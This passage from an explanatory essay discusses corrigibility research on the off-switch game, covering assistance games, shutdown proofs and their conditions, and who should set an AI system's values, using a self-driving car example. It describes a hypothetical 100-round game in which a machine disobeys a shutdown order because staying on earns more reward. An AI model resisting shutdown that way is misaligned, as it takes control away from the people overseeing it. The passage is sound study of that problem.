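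These replies make the approach more credible as one safeguard among several, but they do not restore the guarantee. Carey argues that a designer would have to make the machine uncertain about everything that could matter, and that this would take far too much computation. He also discusses a proposal that a machine follow a person's orders at first and check whether its model predicts them well. That would catch some faults, but continuing uncertainty was supposed to make such checks on learned preferences less necessary.

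*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed. If the passenger sees a cyclist that the camera missed, the machine doesn't know what she has observed, so the proof doesn't apply when her instruction matters most.

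Repeated decisions cause another problem. The post describes a game of 100 rounds in which one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. When the machine proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut down, the machine disobeys because it does better by staying on and proposing the other action in the next round. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this problem, since the person can then reject an action without asking for a shutdown.

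In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the machine five separate scores and ranks deference above task reward, so no gain on the task can make up for disobeying. Nayebi proves results for the off-switch game, including versions with several steps and incomplete information. As with Carey's hard-coded switch, the designer decides in advance that the machine must defer.

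### Who should decide?

Deference gives the final decision to whoever holds the switch, which in the car is the passenger. Suppose she likes to brake late, and only her own comfort is at stake because the jolt sometimes hurts her neck. She knows better than an engineer how much a sore neck matters to her. If he overrides her for her own good, which philosophers call paternalism, he replaces her judgement with his where hers is probably better. He can reasonably tell her about the injuries and ask again, but if she still wants to brake late, the car should do it.

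The case for overriding a preference is stronger when the person can't understand the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the toddler should not have the switch because a toddler's ability to reason is limited, and they stress that this argument does not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Rossi and Mattei describe parents who stop a recommendation system from offering their children certain films, even ones the children would enjoy. They also describe a doctor who doesn't want a support system to recommend a drug that usually works, because the drug would affect a patient's quality of life. The doctor's case is more doubtful, since an adult patient may be the best judge of that trade-off.

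A rolling stop also endangers people outside the car. The cyclist could lose far more in a collision than the passenger, and he hasn't agreed to the risk. Respecting her choices about her own life doesn't give her authority over his. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* takes the general position that ethical principles should override personal preferences when they conflict. An assistance game with one passenger doesn't settle the matter, because the car's objective is to maximise her reward and the cyclist isn't a player.

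Even careful, legal driving puts other people at some risk, so a rule that nobody may endanger anyone would ban all driving. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. For driving, legislators and regulators do much of this in public, and people can challenge their decisions. Chatbot developers have more freedom to write their own rules, such as how frankly a chatbot should disagree with a user.

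This gives the designer a good deal of power. Rossi and Mattei ask who should choose the ethical boundaries, since people's views on them differ across cultures and change over time. They want affected users and communities, consumer groups and policymakers to have a say. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) uses CP-nets to model when people think somebody may override a rule. This could help designers avoid enforcing a rule more rigidly than the people who live by it do, but it would not settle whose view to follow when people disagree.

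A designer can also impose values without writing any rule. In one system that Rossi and Mattei describe, the designer chooses how far learned ethical constraints outweigh the user's preferences. The CP-net method has two thresholds that someone must set. If an engineer raises the first from 0.2 to 0.3, the neighbour's car starts rolling through the stop sign. Unless the company publishes the threshold, neither the neighbour nor the cyclist can object.
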